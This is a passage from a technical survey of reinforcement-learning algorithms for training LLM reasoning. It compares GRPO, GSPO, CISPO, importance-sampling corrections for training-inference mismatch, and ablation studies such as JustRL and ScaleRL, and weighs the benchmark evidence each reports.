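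A month later, Zheng and colleagues published GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization), which uses one ratio for the whole answer:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO's importance ratio is the geometric mean of the answer's token ratios. If it passes the limit, GSPO drops the entire answer from the update. Zheng and colleagues argue that the correction should apply to the whole answer because the reward does, and that a ratio based on a single sampled token is mostly noise.

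The table shows the weight on each token's log-probability gradient, before any averaging over length, for a correct four-token answer. All three methods use an advantage of +1 and an upper limit of 1.2.

| Probability when sampled | Probability now | Ratio | GRPO | GSPO | CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 0.75 |
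| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

GRPO drops the rare token, CISPO keeps it at a reduced weight, and GSPO gives all four tokens the same weight. If the answer were wrong, GRPO would instead drop the third token, because its probability has already fallen by more than 20%, and would give the first a weight of −2. CISPO would keep the third token and limit the first token's weight to −1.2.

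The limits used in real GSPO training are far tighter, because averaging over thousands of tokens brings $s$ close to 1. Zheng and colleagues let $s$ range from 0.0003 below 1 to 0.0004 above it. If the four tokens belonged to a 4,000-token answer whose other ratios were exactly 1, $s$ would be 1.00011 and GSPO would keep every token. In a 1,000-token answer, $s$ would be 1.00045, which is above the upper limit, so GSPO would discard all 1,000 tokens.

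### How well the new ratios work

MiniMax compared CISPO with DAPO and GRPO on Qwen2.5-32B, using DAPO's training problems. CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half the training steps. It also did better than DAPO in later scaling runs by Khatri and colleagues. But CISPO alone did not make M1's training stable. When MiniMax raised the answer limit from 40,000 tokens towards 80,000, wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones, and the ends of long answers turned to gibberish. MiniMax then lowered CISPO's cap, stopped repetitive answers early and changed how it averaged the loss.

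In Zheng and colleagues' runs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO reached higher scores than GRPO with the same compute, although it discarded about a hundred times as many tokens. GRPO also did not converge normally without Routing Replay, which records which experts the old policy used and forces the new policy to use them when computing ratios. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports more mixed experience with the same model. Plain GRPO did not always collapse under conservative settings, but GSPO was the safer default.

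GSPO's success is better established than the explanation for it. Standard importance sampling would weight an answer by how much more likely it has become. For a 1,000-token answer with $s = 1.0004$, that weight is $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, but GSPO uses 1.0004. Weights this close to 1 barely correct for the change in policy, so GSPO is nearly the same as REINFORCE with a filter that removes answers on which the policy has moved too far. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested this by removing the weights but keeping the filter. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the learning curves with and without weights mostly overlapped.

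The filter also does not account for where in the answer the policy changed. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes this and computes ratios over segments of an answer instead.

### Correcting for the mismatch

The report that presented CISPO also contained the first repair to the mismatch itself. M1's reward did not rise at first. MiniMax compared the two engines layer by layer and found that the main source of error was the output layer, which turns the network's final activations into scores for each token. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the engines' probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the reward began to rise. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried the same change in vLLM but still found a gap, as they report in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*.

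They recommend truncated importance sampling (TIS), which multiplies each token's gradient by $k$ but caps this weight at a constant $C$. IcePop, which the Ling Team at Inclusion AI introduced for its trillion-parameter model Ring-1T, uses $k$ only when it lies between 0.5 and 5, and otherwise drops the token. If $C$ is 3, TIS gives a token with $k = 9$ a weight of 3 and a token with $k = 0.3$ a weight of 0.3. IcePop drops both tokens.

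TIS improved the training of a 32-billion-parameter dense model. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the engines differed less, it did not always help but did no harm. TIS also lets developers use faster sampling methods that increase the mismatch. Sampling took about 70% of the training time in the larger experiment, and Yao and colleagues sped it up by running the inference engine with 8-bit numbers. With TIS, 8-bit sampling matched the results of ordinary 16-bit sampling.

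*Every Step Evolves* (2025), the Ring-1T report, compares IcePop with TIS on a smaller mixture-of-experts model. IcePop improved a starting score of 63% on AIME 2025 by over 14% and stayed ahead of TIS throughout. On Ring-1T, the mismatch between the training and inference engines and the size of the gradients grew rapidly under GRPO but stayed under control with IcePop. *INTELLECT-3* adopted the same limits, and its developers considered them critical because an uncorrected run could crash after several days.

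Fixed limits on $k$ affect some tokens more than others. Yu and colleagues separate the mismatch between the engines from the token's probability. They measure the mismatch by $d$, the training engine's odds for the token divided by the inference engine's odds.

If the training engine gives the token probability $p$, then $k = p + (1-p)\,d$. With $d = 8$, $k$ is 7.3 for a token with $p = 0.1$ but only 1.07 for one with $p = 0.99$. The same disagreement can therefore exceed a limit on $k$ for unlikely tokens but not for likely ones. Yu and colleagues cap $d$ instead of $k$, which gave the best average on five mathematics benchmarks for all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. When they let the cap become tighter than the rounding of the stored probabilities, average accuracy fell from 34.8% to 29.0%.

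### Removing the mismatch

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blamed the mismatch on the number format. Most laboratories train with bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that covers a wide range of values with little precision. The next number it can represent above 1 is 1.0078. The older format FP16 also has 16 bits but uses more of them for precision, so its next number above 1 is 1.00098. Its narrower range can turn small gradients into zeros, which software prevents by scaling the gradients up during the calculation.

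To test the change, Qi and colleagues collected 1,460 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100% on these problems. They ran some methods in two codebases, so two rows have two values.

| Method | Format | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73%, 84% | collapsed |
| GRPO with TIS | BF16 | 82%, 88% | collapsed |
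| GRPO with a mask on whole answers | BF16 | 95% | stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with the exact ratio | FP16 | 99% | stable |

On AIME 2024, the masked version reached 34% and FP16 reached 39%. With FP16, the differences between algorithms almost disappeared. FP16 also helped in runs with a 14-billion-parameter dense model and with Qwen3-30B-A3B. Qi and colleagues caution that FP16's narrow range could cause overflows in extremely large models.

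*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* isolates the cause better than experiments that change the number format, which affects more than the mismatch. The paper introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. Qwen3-30B-A3B was trained with REINFORCE, with one update per batch so that no rollouts were out of date. Its AIME 2024 score peaked at about 29% and then fell to 7% with vLLM, but reached 53% with VeXact. A dense model with 1.7 billion parameters also trained more stably with VeXact, so the mismatch alone can destabilize training even without a router.

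### DeepSeek's repairs to GRPO

DeepSeek kept GRPO and repaired it in four places, as *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes.

The first repair multiplies the KL penalty by the importance ratio. At the first update on a batch, this gives the penalty the same gradient as the REINFORCE++ penalty, so the gradient is no longer so large for tokens that have become very rare.

The second drops wrong answers on which the policy has moved too far from the inference engine's probabilities. DeepSeek measures this movement by the average log-ratio per token, which equals $-\log s$ for GSPO's $s$ if both use the same old probabilities. The rule therefore adds one side of GSPO's filter to GRPO's token-level clip.

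The other two repairs make training reuse choices made during sampling. Keep Routing forces the training engine to use the experts that the inference engine chose, and DeepSeek has used it since a model released in March 2025. Keep Sampling Mask makes the training engine exclude the same very unlikely tokens that were excluded during sampling, so both engines compute probabilities over the same set of tokens. DeepSeek calls Keep Routing crucial for stability, but gives no scores from runs with and without each repair.

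### Softer limits

SAPO (Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization), from the Qwen team in late 2025, replaces GRPO's all-or-nothing clip with a smooth gate that reduces a token's gradient as its importance ratio moves away from 1. The gate reduces the gradient faster for tokens with negative advantages.

DPPO (Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization), from 2026, keeps a cut-off but applies it to an estimate of how far the whole token distribution has moved. A token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 has a ratio of 2, though the change is only one percentage point. A token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of 0.81, which GRPO's clip allows, though the change is 19 points. DPPO's simplest version uses the difference in probability instead of the ratio, so it restrains the second change more than the first.

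*Clipping Bottleneck* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) tested which part of the clipped objective limits performance by modifying DAPO and running each version three times. Changing the size of the advantages had little effect. The best AIME 2024 score was about 37% for DAPO, 38% with raw rewards instead of normalised advantages, and 37% with random noise changing each advantage by up to 20%. Training collapsed when the same noise was applied to the importance ratio and so also changed which tokens were clipped. When the noise changed a token's weight but the original ratio still determined which tokens were clipped, the score rose to about 40%.

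Their explanation of the last result is inconsistent. Under their formula, a token outside the limit contributes nothing, regardless of its noisy weight, yet they attribute the gain to tokens that the noise brought back within the limit. Their later experiments support the second claim. Restoring only those tokens reproduced the gain, but exaggerating the weights of tokens already within the limit did not.

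The resulting method, Near-boundary Stochastic Rescue (NSR), multiplies the ratio of each clipped token by a random number between 0.9 and 1.1, and keeps the token if the result falls inside the limit. With DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, a token with a ratio of 1.35 has a 24% chance of being kept, and one with a ratio above 1.42 has none. The table gives AIME 2024 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Treatment of tokens outside the limit | Average of three runs | Standard deviation |
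|---|---|---|
| Drop them all (DAPO) | 35.8% | 1.2 |
| Keep some at random, with the limit as their weight | 37.8% | 1.7 |
| Reduce the weight smoothly (best of three versions) | 39.0% | 1.6 |
| NSR | 40.8% | 1.6 |

NSR's lead of 4.9 points over DAPO is more than four standard errors. Its lead of 1.8 points over the best smooth rule could be due to chance, so the results support softer limits in general, but not random rescue in particular. This model gained only 1.7 points on AIME 2025. Qwen3-8B gained 6.4 points on AIME 2024 and 4.3 on AIME 2025, and adding NSR to GSPO raised Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores on the same exams by 4.5 and 2.1 points. All the models came from the Qwen family.

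### What developers use

Developers have not settled on one algorithm. Qwen used GSPO for its later Qwen3 models and MiniMax used CISPO for M1, while DeepSeek and the Ling Team kept GRPO and added repairs for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ring-1T. The Ling Team used IcePop only for Ring-1T's reasoning stage and returned to plain GRPO for general tasks. Smaller projects are also split. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) trained models to review scientific papers with GSPO, and *SciLENS* (2026) trained a research agent with IcePop. The Ling Team has since published KPop, which drops a token when the KL divergence between the two engines' probabilities for it is too large.

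To compute the advantage, *DeepSeek-V3.2* and *INTELLECT-3* both subtract the group's average reward from each answer's reward and do not divide by the group's standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO had proposed. DeepSeek's formula still divides by the length of each answer, a step Dr. GRPO had also removed.

### New ideas or fewer errors

Several of these changes, including the 32-bit output layer, FP16, Keep Routing and Keep Sampling Mask, make the software carry out the algorithm as written. They can bring large gains, as VeXact's 53% against 7% shows, but each error can be removed only once. A laboratory whose engines already agree would therefore gain nothing from a better correction for mismatch.

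TIS and CISPO change the learning rule by capping importance weights, an idea that Qi and colleagues trace to IMPALA, a 2018 reinforcement learning system. CISPO's contribution was to recognise that PPO's clip was discarding useful tokens and that capping the weights would keep them. GSPO's length-normalised ratio has a stronger claim to be new, though its benefit seems to come from the filter. SAPO, DPPO and NSR refine the decision that PPO's clip introduced in 2017.

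The FP16 experiments suggest that part of the reported gain from new algorithms came from tolerating numerical errors better. GSPO, for example, outlasted GRPO with TIS under BF16, even though its formula does not use the inference engine's probabilities. Numerical error cannot explain the whole gain, because MiniMax's objection to clipping concerns repeated updates on old rollouts, a problem that exact arithmetic would not fix. Qi and colleagues made only four updates per batch in their main test, compared with MiniMax's 16, so there was less of this problem for CISPO-like rules to fix.

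Mixtures of experts, 8-bit sampling and weight updates in the middle of an answer make training more efficient, but they also add errors by pushing importance ratios further from 1. Some of the later repairs therefore allow faster training without raising benchmark scores, so those scores don't reflect their value.

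## August 2025 to 2026: testing tricks singly and together

Most of the evidence for these tricks came from their inventors, and each team used its own models, problems and settings. From August 2025, other researchers tested many tricks in one codebase, or removed parts of a recipe to see what would get worse.

### One codebase, four models

*Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025 as *Part I*, compared common tricks on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. It used both the base version of each model and the "aligned" version, which Qwen's developers had already trained to reason and follow instructions. The plain recipe was PPO's clipped loss without a critic, with eight answers to each of 128 problems per batch and usually a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Each training set had 5,000 easy, medium or hard problems, and the tests were six mathematics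 benchmarks.

| Trick | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| Upper clip limit of 1.28 instead of 1.2 | little effect on entropy, no gain in accuracy | slower loss of entropy, higher accuracy |
| Token-level loss instead of an average per answer | faster learning, higher accuracy | usually lower accuracy |

A plausible cause of the clipping result is that clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens in the base models, so a looser limit had little to change. The DAPO paper reported a 2-point gain with a base model, but its training made 16 updates per batch, which gives ratios more time to reach the limit. In the aligned models, the old limit most often clipped connecting words such as "therefore", "if" and "but", much as MiniMax had found with "However" and "Wait". With the higher limit, clipping fell mainly on words such as "is" and "the".

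Liu and colleagues explain the token-level result less well. They suggest that aligned models already reason steadily, so giving every token equal weight is unnecessary or harmful, but do not show how the harm arises. The aligned models also gained only about 2 points from training with the plain recipe, which left little room for any trick to make a visible difference.

Overlong filtering, which leaves truncated answers out of the loss, helped substantially with a length limit of 8,000 tokens but very little with a limit of 20,000. Many of the answers truncated at 8,000 tokens contained sound reasoning, and filtering kept the model from being penalized for it. At 20,000 tokens, more of the truncated answers were endless repetition. Models trained with the filter at that limit also wrote longer answers than those trained without it, which fits kalomaze's warning that excluding truncated answers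 removes the pressure to finish.

### Two tricks against GRPO and DAPO

The best normalisation in these tests subtracted the group's average reward and divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch, as the second version of REINFORCE++ does. But in a separate test on easy problems, training became more stable when Liu and colleagues stopped dividing by the batch's standard deviation. Nearly all answers to easy problems soon earn the same reward, so the standard deviation shrinks. If 10 of 1,024 answers are wrong, it is 0.098, and normalising over the batch gives each wrong answer an advantage of about −10. Normalising within a group of eight never gives an advantage below −2.65. The rule that Liu and colleagues prefer also divides by the batch's small standard deviation, so its good results on easy problems are hard to explain.

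They combined this normalisation with token-level loss and called the result Lite PPO. It beat both GRPO and DAPO on the base models. With the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO peaked and then declined quickly, while Lite PPO kept improving. DAPO's weaker performance is consistent with the tests of single tricks, in which its higher clip limit had not helped base models.

However, the comparison gave Lite PPO an advantage. Liu and colleagues had chosen its two parts based on their results on the same models and benchmarks, so some of its lead may be due to lucky selection. They present most results as smoothed curves, and their published configuration lists a single random seed. They also tested Lite PPO only on base models, and one of its two parts had done worse on aligned models.

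### JustRL: one stage and fixed settings

By late 2025, recipes for small reasoning models had become elaborate. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lists nine earlier recipes, eight of which split training into stages. The paper examines how well a simple recipe would perform if it ran for long enough.

JustRL uses the standard GRPO code in verl, with eight answers per problem, a constant learning rate, a temperature of 1 and a context of 16,000 tokens. It takes its problems and answer checker from DAPO. It has no KL penalty, dynamic sampling, curriculum or explicit length penalty. The only extra is DAPO's upper clip limit of 1.28, which He and colleagues regard as part of the baseline. They used the same settings for two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The table gives average scores on nine mathematics benchmarks.

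| Starting model | Before training | Elaborate recipe | JustRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1-distilled model | 37.7% | 53.1% (ProRL, second version) | 54.9% |
| Nemotron-1.5B | 56.7% | 63.8% (QuestA) | 64.3% |

JustRL's leads of 1.8 and 0.5 points could easily come from variation between training runs. But equal scores would be enough to support the argument for simplicity, because the ProRL model that JustRL matched had gone through nine stages of training.

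The recipe is simple but takes a lot of compute. Each model took about 15 days on 32 GPUs, or 11,500 GPU-hours, three times as many as DeepScaleR. He and colleagues estimate that JustRL used less than half the compute of QuestA, but they assume that every answer fills the available context, which is twice as long in QuestA. They also assume that dynamic sampling made QuestA discard as many answers as it kept. JustRL generated about 7.0 million answers. QuestA kept 4.1 million, so if it discarded as many, it generated 8.2 million. The saving therefore depends mostly on how much longer QuestA's answers were.

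### Two additions that made JustRL worse

He and colleagues then added two common tricks to the run that started from DeepSeek's model. One was DAPO's gradual penalty for answers that come within 4,000 tokens of the limit. The other was DeepScaleR's more lenient checker, which is less likely to reject a correct answer because of how it is written.

| Recipe | AIME 2024 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| JustRL | 55% | 1.2–1.4 |
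| + length penalty | 50% | 0.5–0.6 |
| + length penalty and lenient checker | 45% | 0.5–0.6 |

The curves separated only after about 2,000 steps. He and colleagues conclude that the penalty pushed the model towards short answers before it had explored enough alternatives. The entropy figures support this account of the first 5-point loss, but not of the second, because entropy was about equally low with and without the lenient checker. To explain the second loss, they suggest that strict marking forces the model to be more precise. They never tested the lenient checker without the length penalty, so the checker's effect on the original recipe is unknown.

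The penalty may have hurt training because JustRL lacks dynamic sampling. When all eight answers to a problem are correct and only one is long enough to lose reward, GRPO's normalisation penalises that one as heavily as a wrong answer. DAPO discards such groups, but JustRL keeps them and, for them, trains on length alone. All-correct groups were probably common late in training, when about 70% of answers were right. He and colleagues did not test this explanation, which would require adding the penalty and dynamic sampling together.

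The size of the losses is also uncertain. JustRL's final AIME 2024 score is 58% in He and colleagues' training curve but 52.6% in their results table, a gap as large as the apparent effect of the length penalty. The lower entropy is clearer than the lower score, but both come from a few runs of one small model on mathematics.

### What GRPO can lose

In *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (2026), Carrino, Sassella and colleagues removed parts of GRPO itself. They trained three small models on 1,800 grade-school problems from GSM8K, using LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The table gives average scores on five English mathematics benchmarks.

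| Version | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| No importance ratio or clip | 26.5% | 38.3% | 20.2% |
| No negative advantages | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| No ratio or clip, raw rewards instead of advantages | 22.6% | 30.9% | 19.0% |

The version without ratios or clipping beat GRPO in 17 of 27 comparisons across all benchmarks and models, lost nine and tied one. If the two were equally good and the results independent, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The experiment therefore shows that these runs did not need clipping, but it does not show that removing clipping helps. It may not have tested clipping, because the listed GRPO settings omit the number of updates per batch, and with one update every ratio is 1 and the two versions are the same algorithm.

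The evidence for negative feedback is stronger. Without negative advantages, the smallest model collapsed into very short answers within 20 steps, and its score ended below the 19.8% it had before training. Using raw rewards causes a similar problem, because training never pushes down the probability of any answer. It even slightly pushes up the probability of a wrong answer in the right format, since the format earns 0.1 points. This supports one possible explanation for GRPO's lead in Chaudhry's experiment, that the competing method learned only from correct answers.

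### Small comparisons of whole algorithms

Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. Lian then tested the trained models on four general benchmarks. DAPO without dynamic sampling came first or tied for first on all four. It scored 53.3% on GSM8K, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, 50.3% for PPO and 48.4% before training.

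Dynamic sampling brought no improvement and added more than 25% to the time per step. Lian suggests that it can remove all the correct answers to a problem and leave only inferior ones to compare, but DAPO's rule never removes correct answers from a mixed group. More likely, the batches already contained enough mixed groups.

*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mainly compared LoRA with similar methods, but also tested LoRA with three algorithms on DeepSeek's R1-distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model. It found no statistically significant differences between the algorithms. The scores listed for six benchmarks average 36.6% with DAPO, 36.3% with Dr. GRPO and 34.2% with GRPO, but the model averaged 36.6% before any training. The averages printed in the paper are higher, but in those, GRPO only matches the untrained model. Because the model learned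 so little in these runs, they can't show that the choice of algorithm is unimportant.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Math Reasoning*, Zhou trained the same model with each of 14 algorithms for 675 steps and got much larger gains. The table gives some of the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|
| None | 38.0% |
| DAPO | 45.7% |
| CISPO | 46.4% |
| GRPO with IcePop | 47.2% |
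| GRPO with TIS | 47.4% |
| GSPO | 47.5% |
| GRPO | 47.8% |
| PPO | 47.9% |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 48.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 48.6% |
| SAPO | 48.9% |

Plain GRPO added 9.8 points, and the best variant added 1.1 more. The 14 averages have a standard deviation of 0.9 points, which may be little more than the variation between repeated runs of one algorithm. Differences this small do not support a ranking, though Zhou ranks the algorithms and gives a reason for each success.

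DAPO's results show how much such comparisons depend on the setting. The rows use different benchmarks, so only the score differences are worth comparing.

| Comparison | Starting model | GRPO | DAPO | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO's developers | Qwen2.5-32B | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Yin and colleagues | R1-distilled 1.5B, with LoRA | 34.2% | 36.6% | +2.4 |
| Lian, no dynamic sampling | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 35.2% | 36.4% | +1.2 |
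| Zhou | R1-distilled 1.5B | 47.8% | 45.7% | −2.1 |

The first run used a much larger base model and a limit of 20,000 tokens. Its plain GRPO baseline had the faults that DAPO fixes.

### Why the gains do not add up

Two tricks that fix the same problem add less together than the sum of what each adds alone. Suppose entropy collapse lowers a run's score by 10 points. One trick prevents 60% of the loss and another prevents 50%, so alone they add 6 and 5 points. If the second prevents half of whatever loss the first leaves, together they prevent 80% and add 8 points, not 11. A similar overlap may explain how JustRL matched recipes with many more parts. With the higher clip limit, its entropy stayed roughly level for 4,000 steps, leaving little collapse for a temperature schedule or similar trick to prevent. The same pattern had appeared in Rainbow, where removing double Q-learning barely lowered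 performance.

Tricks can also work against each other. The higher clip limit keeps entropy up, while the length penalty in JustRL brought it down, so a team that adopted both would be using one trick to offset the other. The same penalty had appeared to help in DAPO. If dynamic sampling made it safe there, testing each trick alone would underestimate the gain from combining them.

Many of the null results arose simply because the baseline lacked the fault that the trick corrects. Raising the clip limit did little for base models that rarely reached it. TIS and IcePop correct a mismatch that is usually small in dense models like the one Zhou trained, and on that model they scored slightly below plain GRPO. A published gain therefore depends partly on how severe the fault was in the baseline, and may shrink when another team starts from a baseline with less of it.

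### Tricks that may matter only in larger runs

A trick that doesn't improve a small run may still keep a large one from failing. Zhou expects this of TIS, IcePop and GSPO, conjecturing that they would help with mixture-of-experts models and longer training. The JustRL paper likewise accepts that its method might need more techniques at larger scale.

There is already good evidence on numerical mismatch from the collapse of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the VeXact experiment and the crashes that INTELLECT-3's developers reported. A comparison that uses only small dense models in short runs could miss both failures.

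Short runs are a further limitation. Lian trained for 520 steps, Zhou for 675, and Liu and colleagues for at most 500. In JustRL, a length penalty that seemed sensible turned out to be harmful, but its effect appeared only after about 2,000 steps. Longer runs could therefore reveal harms as well as benefits.

An apparently redundant trick is most worth keeping when it guards against a known failure and has little downside. TIS meets both conditions. It guards against collapse, which can waste weeks of computing, and in Zhou's comparison it scored less than half a point below plain GRPO, a gap that could be chance. The case is weaker for staged training or hints, which add work to every run, because JustRL matched the results of methods that use them. To find out whether a particular trick is needed, researchers have to remove it from a long run of a large model, as Khatri and colleagues did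 with several parts of their own recipe.

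## October 2025 to October 2026: efficiency and ceilings in large training runs

In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues at Meta and several universities published the largest study so far of which techniques matter in long runs. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in one codebase and combined the best existing techniques into a recipe called ScaleRL. Their longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which ran on older hardware.

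### How the study measured progress

Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on worked solutions. The training problems came from POLARIS, a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held out 1,000 of these at random and, every 100 steps, measured the model's average pass rate on them, with 16 attempts per problem. With 16,000 attempts per measurement, sampling noise is at most 0.4 percentage points, far less than on AIME. But the held-out problems are of the same kind as the training problems, so a high score on them does not guarantee a high score on a different exam.

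They then fitted their S-shaped curve to each run to estimate its ceiling $A$, its midpoint $C_{\text{mid}}$ (the compute at which half the gain has been made) and its steepness $B$. Reaching 90% of the gain takes nine times the midpoint compute if $B$ is 1, and three times if $B$ is 2. Khatri and colleagues treat a higher $B$ as higher efficiency, which is right only after the midpoint, because a steeper curve lies lower before it.

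Two of their runs show that a recipe can score higher early in training but lower later. One limited answers to about 14,000 tokens and the other to about 32,000. The run with the shorter limit had a fitted ceiling of 0.610 and a midpoint of 2,542 GPU-hours, compared with 0.645 and 11,272 GPU-hours for the other. Their values of $B$ were nearly equal, at 1.92 and 1.89. The table gives the scores these curves imply if both runs start at 30%, a figure chosen for illustration.

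| Compute (GPU-hours) | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.8% | 34.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.8% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 64.0% |

The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. They would cross at about 40,000 if the starting score were 20%, and at about 28,000 if it were 40%. At 4,000 GPU-hours, the limit that eventually scores higher would still be more than 17 points behind.

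### Adding tricks and removing them

Khatri and colleagues began with a simple recipe, close to GRPO but without a KL penalty and with DAPO's higher clip limit. They first switched to PipelineRL, which runs generation and training at the same time instead of alternating between them, and sends each new set of weights to the generators, even in the middle of an answer. This left fewer GPUs idle and kept the rollouts closer to the current policy.

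After adopting PipelineRL, they tested the other choices by adding them one at a time, mostly using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per test. They then ran leave-one-out tests on the combined recipe, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each.

| Choice in ScaleRL | Alternative | Effect when added to the simple recipe | Effect of undoing it in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit output layer | lower precision | ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | little difference |
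| CISPO loss | DAPO's clipped loss | much higher ceiling | similar ceiling, $B$ fell from 2.01 to 1.77 |
| Leaving out zero-variance groups | counting them in the average | higher ceiling | similar ceiling |
| PipelineRL | alternating generation and training | similar ceiling, much more efficient | similar ceiling, less efficient |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation | dividing by the group's | about the same | similar ceiling |

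GSPO also beat DAPO's loss by a wide margin when added to the simple recipe, and CISPO was slightly better than GSPO late in training. Leaving advantages undivided, as Dr. GRPO does, gave about the same result as the two divisions in the table. The choice of normalisation, which became a subject of dispute in March 2025, therefore seems to matter little, at least for this model and these problems.

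Khatri and colleagues trained ScaleRL three times to judge which differences in fitted ceilings were real. The ceilings varied by up to ±0.015, so they adopted a margin of 0.02. Every version with one component undone had a ceiling within that margin of ScaleRL's. Three runs of one stable recipe give only a rough margin, which is probably too narrow for the shorter, less stable runs of the simple recipe.

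The drop in $B$ from 2.01 to 1.77 is modest. If the midpoint stays the same, reaching 90% of the total gain takes about 16% more compute. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of efficiency may also have exaggerated such differences. They set every version's ceiling to the average and refitted the curves, so a version with a slightly lower true ceiling would appear slower instead.

### Why the two kinds of test disagree

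Using a 32-bit output layer raised the simple recipe's ceiling by 0.09, but reverting this change in ScaleRL made little difference. This is largely because the 32-bit layer and CISPO overlap. The layer makes importance ratios more accurate and CISPO limits the harm from inaccurate ones, so each has less to fix when the other is in use. The simple recipe with only the 32-bit layer added had an estimated ceiling of 0.61, the same as the full ScaleRL recipe, which closely fits this explanation.

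Rainbow's removal tests could not show whether two parts seemed redundant only because each made up for the other's absence. Here the tests on the simple recipe help, because that recipe had neither CISPO nor the 32-bit layer, and its ceiling was only 0.52. Someone who relied only on the removal tests and dropped both could lose most of the improvement.

Instability is another likely cause. The simple recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers ran past the length limit. Adding the 32-bit layer delayed the breakdown to about 6,000 GPU-hours, and adding CISPO delayed it to about 7,000. When a run levels off because it is about to fail, the fitted curve has a low ceiling. Some of the apparent gains in ceiling may therefore have been gains in stability, which wouldn't help a recipe that is already stable.

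The result of a removal test also depends on the model. When Khatri and colleagues repeated the precision test on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model from Meta, the 32-bit layer did help. This agrees with earlier evidence that numerical mismatch harms such models more.

Khatri and colleagues kept CISPO partly because it needs less tuning. Capping its importance weights at 4, 5 or 8 gave nearly the same results, whereas DAPO's performance ceiling rose and then fell as they raised the upper clip limit. GSPO needed limits about ten times as wide as its developers had used, and several GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout, a mixture-of-experts model of the kind GSPO was largely designed to stabilise. They looked for a bug and found none.

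### Five recipes compared

Khatri and colleagues also ran their own versions of four published recipes. Magistral is a reasoning model from the French company Mistral.

| Recipe | Loss | Generation and training | 32-bit output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | clipped, limits 0.8 and 1.2 | alternate | no |
| DAPO | clipped, limits 0.8 and 1.26 | alternate | no |
| Magistral | as DAPO | overlap | no |
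| MiniMax | CISPO | alternate | yes |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | overlap | yes |

ScaleRL had the highest fitted ceiling, at 0.61. In longer runs, ScaleRL and MiniMax stayed close to their predicted curves, while GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. In their ICLR 2026 slides, Khatri and colleagues conclude that longer training cannot fix a recipe with a low ceiling.

The comparison somewhat favours ScaleRL, because its designers chose its parts using the same model and held-out problems as the comparison. They did try to be fair to DAPO and MiniMax. Their software could not replace zero-variance groups efficiently, so they gave these two recipes batches of 1,280 answers instead of 768, which left more than 768 after those groups were removed.

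MiniMax's lower ceiling is hard to reconcile with the removal tests. MiniMax's recipe has CISPO and the 32-bit layer, the two changes that most improved the simple recipe. It lacks PipelineRL and some smaller additions, such as permanently dropping problems the model solves at least 90% of the time. But undoing PipelineRL alone changed ScaleRL's ceiling by no more than the margin of error. Either several small reductions add up, or the gap between the two ceilings is partly noise.

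### Larger batches, longer answers and bigger models

Compared with removing a single trick from ScaleRL, changing the scale of the run moved the ceiling more.

| Run | Fitted ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batches of 2,048 answers instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.710 | 4,242 |

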